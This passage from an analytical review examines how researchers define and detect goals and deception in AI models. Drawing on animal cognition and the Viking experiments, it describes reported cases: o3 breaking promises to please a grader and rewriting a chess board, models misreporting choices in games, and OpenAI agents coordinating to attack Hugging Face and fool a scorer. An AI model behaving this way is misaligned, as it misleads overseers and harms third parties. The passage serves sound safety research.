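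Their other argument is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. Whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things then depends on what is yellow in its world, so examining its brain alone would not show which it wants. An intervention can help here, because an experimenter can put down a piece of yellow soap and see whether the mouse pursues it as it would cheese.

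Rajcic and Søgaard also point to a 2024 study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells that track an animal's progress towards a goal. One such cell might become active when the mouse is halfway there, whatever the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice need no explicit representation of the goal, because they can reach it by tracking their progress through a familiar sequence of steps. If they are right, there may be no internal state representing the goal for researchers to find.

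But El-Gaby and colleagues made this discovery by recording from inside the brain, so it is a poor argument against looking there. It suggests that researchers should also look for things other than a stored description of the goal. Arghal and colleagues found something a little similar in their language model. Their probe for upcoming moves could usually estimate how many steps remained in the agent's route, even when it predicted the wrong steps.

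### When behaviour and internal states disagree

Suppose an agent misses the goal square and goes to a cell one away from it, and its activations represent the goal as being in that cell. The most likely explanation is that the agent was pursuing the goal but was wrong about its location, though it would still lose points on a purely behavioural score. Researchers can test this explanation by correcting the map, in the prompt or in the activations, and checking whether the agent's route improves.

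If a system adapts to every change an experimenter makes but no probe can find its goal, the behaviour deserves more weight than the failed probes. The goal may exist in a form nobody thought to look for, as the mouse cells suggest. A failed probe also doesn't invalidate a result like the one for the late version of o3, whose willingness to break a promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. That remains a problem for its developers wherever in the network the belief is stored.

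A probe may also find a goal, or a map, that has no apparent effect on behaviour. This is the weakest evidence that the system has the goal. GPT-OSS-20B could hold information about keys just because keys appear in its input, and a probe would read that information as easily in a model that ignored the keys. A safety team might still want to test the finding further.

What a model writes about its own reasoning is a third source of evidence, and it can conflict with the other two. Højmark and colleagues report that an internal monitor at Anthropic found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In these cases the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it, so the transcripts alone would not have revealed this awareness.

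The firmest conclusions come from reading an internal state and then changing it. According to Højmark and colleagues, probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited training tasks differently from other tasks. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so that representation was affecting what the model did. Another experiment would be needed to determine whether the model wanted the grader's approval or only used the grader's likely standards to work out what the task required.

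## Deciding what counts as deception

When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded finished work, it usually broke its promise not to use a file-editing tool. A supervisor who relied on the promise would have believed something false. Whether that makes the model deceptive depends on the definition. Some definitions depend only on the false belief and what the system gains from it. Others also require an intention to mislead, so anyone who applies them has to work out what the system wants. Some researchers don't say which kind of definition they are using. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39 per cent of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

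### Levels of deception in animals

People who study animals met this problem first, because they can't ask an animal what it intended. In 1986 Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson published a framework that sorts animal deception into levels according to what produces it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the framework for AI, using three levels.

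The lowest level is passive deception. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is watching, and it cannot stop. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare the insect to an image generator trained until a second network can't tell its pictures from real ones.

Conditioned deception responds to the surroundings, but a cue and a reflex are enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it let out, and then whine when it wants to play in the garden. The owner wrongly believes that it needs the toilet, but the dog need not have thought about the owner's beliefs.

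In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect it expects to have on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will overestimate the hand and fold, and would play differently against someone who never folds. Most of the AI behaviour that safety researchers fear is of this kind, such as doing badly on a test because the model reasons that a poor result will get it released.

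An experiment can help distinguish the dog's behavior from the poker player's. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who has clearly stopped believing it, the dog is probably acting out of habit. Heyes and Dickinson's standard for beliefs and desires uses the same logic.

Mitchell and Thompson put innate and learned tricks on separate levels, but this part of the framework does not carry over to AI. The distinction fits animals, since natural selection gave opossums their act over many generations, while each whining dog learned its trick in its own lifetime. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because every stage of its training adjusts the same weights. We could compare the early training on text to evolution and the later stages to a lifetime, but we could as easily compare all of training to evolution and a single conversation to a lifetime. Smith and colleagues merge the two levels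 because, they note, one could call everything a model does reflexive, or call all of it learned.

If a young animal performs a trick it has had no chance to learn, it probably didn't work the trick out for itself. Biologists can't use this shortcut with language models, because every model has been trained. Smith and colleagues keep only the distinction between responding to a cue and responding to what someone else believes, and it takes experiments to find out which a model is doing.

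### Definitions that leave out intent

Mitchell also proposed a definition in 1986 that does not require intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) uses a version of it. Deception occurs when one organism registers, or believes, a signal from another, and the sender benefits from, or wants, the receiver responding as though the signal meant something that is untrue. The paired terms let the definition cover both minds and mechanisms. An angler fish that waggles its lure is deceptive because it benefits when a smaller fish takes the lure for food, regardless of what either fish thinks.

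Accounts like this are called functional. Taylor and Bergen chose one because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. In their version, a model's output is deceptive if it contradicts a truth the model has from its training or prompt, and if misleading a trusting recipient would help the model carry out its instructions.

*AI Deception* (2025), a long survey led from Peking University, sets out a more formal account. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

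- the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
- the action is reasonable, given what the receiver believes;
- the receiver's belief conflicts with the sender's belief.

The last condition is odd in a definition meant to avoid claims about minds. The definition leaves out intention, but applying it still requires finding out what the model believes. The definition also doesn't require the receiver to be wrong. A model that mistakenly believed a shop was closed and persuaded a user that it was open could meet all three conditions, even though the user was right.

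The survey also has to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model makes things up because it lacks information. It proposes three signs that a falsehood is more than an error: it becomes more likely when it benefits the model, it recurs in similar situations, and it leads the receiver to act in the model's favour. Experimenters can check all three without asking what the model intended, although the first comes close to testing whether the model is acting strategically.

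*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines deception more loosely, as influencing someone by giving them false beliefs, with no mention of benefit. The paper acknowledges that this is broader than the ordinary meaning, which usually requires intent. It reserves "strategic deception" for cases that depend on specific rewards or instructions. Smith and colleagues use the same phrase for a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Two papers that report strategic deception may therefore be describing different things.

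### Eighteen models in a guessing contest

Taylor and Bergen tested 18 language models in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose A or B. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first and then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. The prompt did not suggest lying. If the model needed a match to win, it could choose A and announce B, which might lead the other player to avoid B and choose A too.

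Each model played 144 times under each set of conditions. A language model and a human who did not know the conditions both labelled what every message claimed. A second human settled most of their disagreements. The researchers then changed the game to make false messages less useful, or discouraged lying in the prompt.

| Change to the game | Models that misreported their choice significantly less |
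|---|---|
| No outcome earns any points | 11 of 18 |
| The other player chooses before the message arrives | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |
| Both players can do best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |

The highest rates of misreporting in Matching Pennies were about 50 per cent. Taylor and Bergen point out that a perfectly rational player facing an equally rational partner would also misreport half the time, because always lying is as predictable as never lying. But a model whose messages had nothing to do with its choices would be wrong half the time too.

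*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the extreme case of a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The machine trades and denies it in a quarter of runs, but whether the denial would fool anyone has no effect on whether the machine makes it. It would do this just as often when there was nothing to gain. Eleven of the models misreported less when no points were available, so coin-tossing does not explain their behaviour.

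The cooperative game supports the same conclusion. Both players did best when both chose A, while B was the safe choice. The models announced A and chose B in 244 trials, and did the reverse in only 66. They seem to have encouraged their partner to cooperate while protecting themselves.

Taylor and Bergen say that their results don't bear on whether language models scheme intentionally. Games of this type are probably in the training data, so a model may have recognised the situation and bluffed as players in those games do. The study also includes models as old as GPT-3.5, so we can learn little about current models from the rates it reports. Its design is still useful. The researchers changed one feature of the game at a time and showed that false messages depended on whether they could benefit the model, which they could not have shown with a single transcript.

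Under this definition, a model that chooses A and announces B in Matching Pennies has deceived the other player. Strangely, the definition also implies that the same false message is not deception when no points are at stake, because the model has nothing to gain.

### Definitions that require intent

Francis Ward and three colleagues, among them Tom Everitt, proposed a stricter definition in 2023. As Starace and colleagues summarise it, one agent deceives another about a claim if

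1. it intentionally causes the other's decision;
2. the other believes the claim, and the claim is false;
3. it does not itself believe the claim.

Ward and colleagues define intention and belief so that an observer can test for both. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To check, we imagine that the outcome will happen anyway and ask whether a different policy would then suit the agent just as well.

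Suppose a seller falsely says that a car has never been in an accident, and the buyer signs the contract. If the buyer had been certain to sign anyway, the seller could just as well have told the truth. The seller therefore lied to get the signature, which means the seller intended the buyer to sign.

On this account, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. A seller who refuses to drive the car on a motorway does not believe that it is undamaged. If an agent would act the same either way, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it believes the claim.

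The definition doesn't require a lie. The seller could mislead the buyer with a true remark, such as that the car passed its last inspection. The definition does require intent, but Starace and colleagues call it "functional" because everything in it can be read from behaviour. Elsewhere in this literature, a "functional" account is one that drops intention altogether, so a reader has to check which meaning is in use.

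*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a psychologist's definition of human deception to language models by "omitting human-related behaviors". The adapted version drops non-verbal signals and emotional information but still requires a deliberate attempt and a belief that the model itself considers false, which are the hardest requirements to check in a model. The study's evidence of a deliberate attempt was lopsided errors on puzzles about which people can contact one another. Shkolnikov objects that a model might make such errors just because one type of puzzle is harder for it.

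### A model that misleads Alice

Smith and colleagues illustrate conditioned deception with a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. If Alice asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Lyon", but it gives Bob the right answer.

The closest real models are in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned models on dialogues in which a speaker labelled "Assistant 1" always told the truth and another labelled "Assistant 2" always lied. They define a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly when asked in the ordinary way.

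The definitions disagree about the Alice model, assuming that its prompt just tells it to answer questions.

| Account | Verdict | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | A lie | Ask the same question as Bob |
| *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* | Deception, if Alice believes the answer | Find out what Alice believes afterwards |
| Taylor and Bergen | Not deception, because a wrong answer doesn't serve the instructions | Compare with a task in which misleading Alice would help |
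| *AI Deception* | Doubtful, because the model gains nothing from what Alice does | Vary whether her actions bring the model any reward |
| Ward and colleagues | Probably not deception, because misleading her is not the model's reason | Make her decision certain in advance and see whether the model still answers wrongly |
| Smith and colleagues | Probably conditioned deception | Tell the model that Alice already knows the answer |

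The test for Ward and colleagues' account needs a small reward for accuracy. If Alice will book a hotel in Lyon whatever the model says, a model that lied to get her to book it no longer has a reason to lie, but without the reward it has no reason to stop either. With the reward, a model that lied only to influence her decision should tell the truth, while one that reacts to her name may keep lying.

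Starace and colleagues assess intention at the level of the design, which can change whether a model counts as deceptive. If the developers built the model to mislead people called Alice, it meets the requirement of intent even if it has no aims of its own. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent. This approach makes sense for deciding who is responsible for the harm, but it doesn't help predict what the model will do outside its training.

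Most of these accounts also depend on whether the model knows the right answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their models lied reliably on questions outside the fine-tuning data, and concluded that training had in some sense taught the models to lie and had not just overwritten their knowledge. For models with a trigger, Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that training makes the model treat the trigger as changing which answer is right. We could look for a mismatch between what a model says and what it does. If the model tells Alice that the capital of France is Lyon, but buys her a ticket to Paris when she asks for a train to the capital, it is acting on the truth.

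A model's persistence in a lie is weaker evidence of an intent to deceive than it seems. Pacchiardi and colleagues asked fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 follow-up questions such as "Are you sure about that?" A version whose training dialogues ended after one answer stood by its lies 47 per cent of the time. A version trained on longer dialogues, in which the speaker also confirmed the answer, stood by them every time. The second version had seen examples of how to respond to a follow-up, so its greater persistence doesn't show that it was more determined to deceive.

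Shkolnikov tried the last test in the table in a different setting. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system called Alpha that had received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. The prompt said either that Alpha's manager knew nothing about where the trade came from or that the manager had already seen the tip. Shkolnikov then asked the models whether non-public information had reached them, and measured how strongly each one favoured the answer that hid the tip before it generated any words. When the manager did not already know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen.

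A stick insect or an opossum would not pass this test, but the result depends heavily on how the questions are worded. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. A sceptic could also say that the models had learned a more complicated reflex, "hide things from people who don't know them", from stories in which people do that. Experimenters can make this explanation less plausible by changing what the recipient knows in unfamiliar ways, but no single test will rule out every reflex.

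### Why confident examples are hard to find

Smith and colleagues examined these cases to learn how anyone could test a deception detector, such as a probe that reads a model's activations and flags possible deception. Researchers need transcripts that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not have enough of them.

Many examples may show only conditioned deception. In one experiment, developers trained a model to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and a second copy used the summary to make the decision. The training data rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The first copy learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which conveyed the bias without triggering the penalty.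 It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that finding out would require investigation.

Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. Researchers often put a well-behaved model in a story to get it to lie. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would mark the reply as dishonest. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience, and the model may have been doing something similar. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

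Shkolnikov's trading experiment adds to this doubt. Telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made them hide the tip more, even when hiding it would forfeit the profits. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a model given a role can adopt the way of talking that goes with the role without adopting the goal that is supposed to explain that talk.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and expected it to lie about its identity. But it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, unlike when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the instruction had probably changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still knew who made it would have labelled every such answer a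 lie.

The same mistake is less likely with animals. An intentional explanation has three parts: what an animal wants, what it believes and what it does. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. Biologists usually have a fair idea of what an animal wants, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. In a plain conversation, they also can't easily compare what the model says with what it does, because it only produces words.

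### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues considered five ways to manage without confident labels, and found each useful but none sufficient. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for statements the model knows are false. These are easier to produce in the laboratory, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. Smith and colleagues suggest that a perfect detector of known falsehoods would also catch every strategic deceiver, but that holds only if deceivers have to say false things. Starace and colleagues describe a game character, built to mislead other AI agents, that used misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8 per cent of its successful deceptions. A detector of false statements would have missed nearly all of these, unless someone followed up with a question that forced the character to lie.

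Researchers can also label deception using the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. "I will mislead the user" is an unusually clear sign of deception. In 2025 Smith and colleagues considered such labels sound for the models of the time. But a dataset built this way labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. A detector could score perfectly on that dataset by recognising talk about deception, and then miss a model that deceives without writing about it.

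Researchers can also fine-tune a model to be deceptive. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does more than what it believes, so it may just produce another Alice model. Training on invented documents, which Højmark and colleagues used to change beliefs about the grader, only sometimes implants a belief, so researchers still have to test for the belief, which they hoped to avoid.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents doing realistic work, such as a coding agent that alters a test to pass it. Such an agent's actions can contradict its words. However, these cases have more possible explanations than laboratory ones, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

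Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody could confirm it without strategic examples. A company is unlikely to halt a release because of an alarm nobody has been able to check.

### Matching the definition to the decision

The main argument for functional definitions is that someone who loses money because of a chatbot's false claim loses the same amount whether or not the chatbot planned it. An investigator can apply such a definition by establishing what the user believed, what was true and who gained, without settling whether machines have intentions. A company can't excuse itself by arguing that its model didn't intend to deceive. Shkolnikov, who objects to drawing conclusions about mechanisms from outputs, accepts that broad definitions are useful for classifying risks.

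They also group together problems that need different remedies. A model may repeat a common misconception because it appears often in the training text, or flatter users because people rated flattering answers highly. Smith and colleagues agree that flattery can do serious harm, for example by encouraging a vulnerable person's delusions. But developers can measure flattery, retrain the model and measure again. A model that was strategically deceiving them might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

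Intentional definitions pick out that model and support predictions that functional ones don't. If a model misleads people to reach some outcome, we can expect it to drop a lie that has stopped working and to invent a new one in a situation its training never covered. The Alice model probably won't do either.

The stricter, intentional definition misses more deception, and intent is so hard to establish that a safety team that waited for proof might never act. A functional definition raises more false alarms but gives earlier warning. It therefore seems reasonable to use the functional definition for recording incidents and protecting users, and the intentional one for deciding how far to trust a model's good behaviour in tests. A developer who used only the functional definition could fix every recorded falsehood and still not know whether the model had been hiding others.

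### Falsehoods without a clear deceiver

Both kinds of definition assume a sender that has the truth and communicates something else. Some systems do not fit that description.

Shkolnikov asked models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked which they had chosen, the models named one, but their answers across runs were spread over all ten options. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have been holding a different choice in each run. When the prompt had assigned a secret option, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of the probability. A model that says "I chose seven" when no option was assigned gives the user a false belief about its past, but it isn't hiding a real choice, because it never made one.

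In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, a random selector, rather than the model, chose which answer to return. The model had read a factual record and favoured the true answer in most cases, but the selector had no information about the truth, and about 53 per cent of the returned answers were false. Less extreme versions of this happen in ordinary use, because software usually picks each word partly at random from the model's ranked options and sometimes takes a lower-ranked one.

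In a more troubling hypothetical case, a company uses one model to read safety tests on its heaters and another to answer customers. The second model never sees the tests, and its developers have trained it on whatever wording led to sales. Customers come to believe that a faulty heater is safe, and the company profits. If the sender is the whole system, there is a false belief, a benefit and a truth the system had available. But if the sender is only the model that wrote to the customers, it may have had no belief about the heater at all.

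Ward and colleagues' test for belief gives different answers in the same way. The first model may order replacement parts, so the system acts as though the heater is faulty, while the second model acts as though it is safe. An engineer could clarify the case by giving the second model the heater's test results. If it then warned customers, the fault was in how the company had connected the two models. If it still called the heater safe, investigators could test it for intent as they would any single model.

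## What a criterion drawn from familiar cases gets wrong

An investigator who tests one model for intent assumes that any intent would be contained in one model. This assumption is easy to miss because it holds for people, who each have one brain in one body. The instruments NASA landed on Mars in 1976 to test for life had similar assumptions built into them, and scientists took decades to find out how much these had affected the results.

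### What the Viking instruments could detect

The two Viking landers each carried three biology experiments that looked for signs of metabolism in scoops of soil. In the Labeled Release experiment, the lander dripped a weak nutrient solution onto the soil. The nutrients contained radioactive carbon, so microbes that consumed them would give off radioactive gas. The Gas Exchange experiment used a richer broth and measured changes in the gases above the soil. The Pyrolytic Release experiment supplied radioactive carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide under a lamp to see whether anything in the soil would turn them into organic matter, as plants do with carbon dioxide.

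At both landing sites, the soil in the Labeled Release experiment gave off radioactive gas soon after the first drops. Heating a sample beforehand to 160 °C, which would kill almost any known microbe, prevented the reaction. Cleland and Chyba quote Harold Klein, the head of the Viking biology team, who wrote in 1978 that without the other experiments on board, scientists would almost certainly have read these data as "presumptive evidence of biology".

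Some of the other results looked more like chemistry. In the Gas Exchange experiment, the soil gave off oxygen as soon as it became damp, even after heating. In the Labeled Release experiment, a second dose of nutrients produced no new burst of gas, although a growing colony should have produced more. The result that persuaded people most came from the gas chromatograph mass spectrometer, which was there to identify compounds in the soil rather than to test for life. It heated samples to as much as 500 °C, analysed the vapours and found no organic molecules. Cleland and Chyba sum up the inference as "no (detected) organics, no life" and call it "psychologically powerful".

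Later work weakened that inference. By 2001, researchers had calculated that the instrument could have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil. Garden soil on Earth holds far more, but the driest desert soils may hold fewer. Steven Benner and colleagues argued in 2000 that the instrument could also have missed organic matter that did not come from living things. Meteorites deliver such matter to Mars, and chemical reactions on the surface may turn it into compounds that do not vaporise easily.

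In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found perchlorate in Martian soil. This salt destroys organic matter when heated, so the Viking instrument may have burned up the molecules it was meant to detect. That weakened the main argument against life in the Viking results, which was that the instrument had found no organic molecules. The Curiosity rover has since found some in Martian rocks. But perchlorate also supports a chemical explanation of the Labeled Release result, because radiation can turn it into reactive compounds that break down nutrients and release gas without any microbes. Most scientists still attribute the result to chemistry, although Gilbert Levin, who designed the experiment, maintained until his death in 2021 that it had found life.

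Cleland and Chyba observe that any search for life on another planet relies on a definition of life, even if no one states it. Viking relied on two. The biology experiments were designed to detect life that metabolises, and one of them, Labeled Release, could only detect organisms that tolerate water and eat what microbes on Earth eat. The chemical instrument could detect life made of carbon compounds that vaporise below 500 °C, if there was enough of it. When the results conflicted, scientists mostly accepted the chemical one. This meant choosing between definitions of life, though they seemed to be just reading an instrument.

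Cleland and Chyba's argument about defining life also applies to tests for goals. Someone who searches transcripts for written plans counts only goals that a model puts into words, and a researcher who calculates MEG will find only goals built from variables in the diagram.

### Abilities that work differently from ours

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways that people who judge a model by human standards can overlook its abilities. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing when something else caused the failure. For example, an animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark.

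Researchers asked language models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did worse on such questions than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Judging a sentence explicitly is a separate skill from following the grammar, and many fluent speakers struggle to explain the rules they follow. Asking a model about its goals may have the same problem, since the answer depends on how well the model can describe itself.

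Comparing systems under unequal conditions can also mislead. In one study, people beat language models at handling clauses nested inside other clauses. Another researcher noticed that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the tester allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that had to fill the blank in a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars: the writer "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that it didn't understand the sentence.

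This line of reasoning needs a limit, because a defender could find an excuse for any failure. An excuse deserves less weight if no experiment could test it. When language models did badly at letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet, some researchers concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles required counting, which the models did poorly without a software tool. That reply is worth taking seriously because researchers can test it by giving the models the tool.

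The second mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's success because the model achieved it differently from how a human would. A network that has memorised a long table of sums can't add, because it fails on sums outside the table, but one that has learned a general method can, even if no person has ever used that method. Millière and Rathkopf care about how general and flexible the method is, not whether it resembles ours.

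The argument is about abilities, but the same reasoning could apply to goals. For example, the mice whose brain cells tracked their progress may have pursued a goal without any stored description of it.

Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that human thought is the only sensible yardstick for language models, since humans are the only undisputed examples of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. They agree that the comparison has to start with humans. But they would use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions every mind must meet, and would revise the list as they learned how the models work. They also want to define abilities without reference to physical materials. If "planning" meant something only a brain can do, no experiment could show that a computer plans.

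That last rule assumes that what a system is made of doesn't matter. Kiefer argues that desire has to arise from the noisy physical activity of the material, and setting materials aside from the start rejects this view without answering it. It would be safer to leave materials out of the test but keep open in the theory whether they matter.

Scientists have made this kind of error before. *Are we smart enough to know how smart AIs are*, in Asterisk, recounts how researchers who feared anthropomorphism spent much of the twentieth century explaining animal behaviour without beliefs or intentions, and later found complex thinking in crows, octopuses and honeybees. The neurobiologist Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap", in which people admit that a performance is impressive but dismiss it as imitation. One example is the eighteenth-century reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston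 who published a book of poems. The suspicion of imitation has a better basis with language models, because they learned from human writing. That is a reason to test for imitation, but it doesn't show that they only imitate.

### Agency in separate pieces

A person has goals, makes plans, knows the situation and can act, all in one body. *Decomposing Agency*, which owencb posted on the LessWrong forum in 2024, argues that these four things can belong to different systems. People already divide them when they hire a planner or a consultant, and AI could make the division much more complete.

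In the post's example, a company listed on the stock market has, as a legal entity, the goal of making money for its shareholders and the power to act, for instance by appointing a chief executive. The company can't plan, so its board of directors does, and the board has a legal duty to plan for the company's goal, whatever the directors want for themselves. The board gets much of its knowledge from employees, and may pay a recruitment firm to find out who is available to be chief executive.

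Suppose an investigator wants to find where a company's desire for profit is located. The recruiters know the candidates but may not care how the company does. A director can explain how to raise profits but might plan equally well for a charity that same evening. The company's articles state the goal but do nothing. If the investigator examines each part alone, looking for something that both wants profit and pursues it, every part may pass as harmless, even though together they close factories and buy up competitors.

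Developers can build an AI system in which a text file holds the goal, one language model makes the plans, another interprets incoming data, and ordinary software carries out the instructions. A tester who examined only the planning model might find that it plans equally well for any goal and has no preference among them. That finding could be correct but reveal little about what the whole system will do. The tester could learn more by changing the goal in the text file and seeing whether the rest of the system behaved differently.

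A criterion drawn from familiar cases can also produce false alarms. A homeowner who wants better locks may ask a model how a burglar would get in. A model that answers well has planned a burglary without having burglary as a goal, but a test that treats skilful planning as a sign of a goal would flag it.

The post does not claim that the components of goal-directedness can always be separated cleanly. Training a model to plan well for any purpose might accidentally give it purposes of its own, and these could distort its plans, as a commission can distort a financial adviser's advice. Each component therefore still needs to be tested. The post describes possible designs but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often a strong planner has no goals.

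### Twelve hundred agents and one objective

The company at least has a charter that sets out its purpose. In July 2026, AI agents formed a group that nobody had designed. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

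OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They tried to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to get past.

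We can explain all this without a group goal. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as showing interest in the scorer, and only 21 as mentioning helping others or strengthening the group. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but the labels fit the simple explanation that each agent wanted to pass its own test and they all faced the same obstacle.

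Other findings fit this account less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the "collective". The investigators saw hardly any agents take from the shared work without contributing, and explicit trades of favours were rare. The project also continued after the agent that began it stepped back. That agent, which had started the main message board, handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger computing budget, and the newcomer went on to direct much of the research. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to this second organiser.

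The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." But an agent in that position that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help anyone. These agents seem to have had some aim beyond their own tasks, but an individual can aim to help the others without the group having a goal of its own.

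An experimenter could separate the two accounts by intervening, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse on ice. They could give one agent a task it could solve alone and see whether it leaves the group. They could also remove an organiser and see whether the rest fill the gap and carry on towards the same end. Something like the second experiment happened by accident early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once and activity fell sharply. The fall is hard to interpret because the group lost most of its workers along with the main coordinators of the attack.

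A group of agents can also consist mostly of copies of one model, which has no close human equivalent. In a summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents ran mainly on one internal OpenAI model, while another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. If 700 such agents agree on a plan, it may be more accurate to speak of one disposition at work in 700 places than of agreement among 700 separately formed minds, as there would be with people. By the reasoning about related species, these agents also provide far fewer than 700 independent examples.

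A criterion based on people, where one body has one set of goals, doesn't tell us which of these descriptions to use. For predicting harm, the choice matters less than the fact that testing one agent alone would have missed a good deal. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so a test for willingness to deceive people might have missed the problem too.

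### Washoe, Nim and the case against scheming

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said that the agents "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own". Wijk and colleagues wrote of "self-risking experiments", a plainer phrase that implies less about motive. The difference matters because people also make the opposite error of seeing human motives wherever behaviour looks human.

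In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) worry that research on AI scheming repeats the errors of an earlier attempt to find a human ability in something that isn't human. They define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They work at the UK AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have named the water and then the bird. Koko, a gorilla, reportedly learned more than a thousand signs, and her trainer, Francine Patterson, announced in 1978 that language was no longer exclusive to humans.

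The psychologist Herbert Terrace shared the excitement and hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild ones. He recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs, and found from the recordings that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long, began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange", and had almost no grammar. Nim had perhaps learned that he would get an orange if he kept signing. Terrace published these results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

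Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Accounts of it often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's main claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

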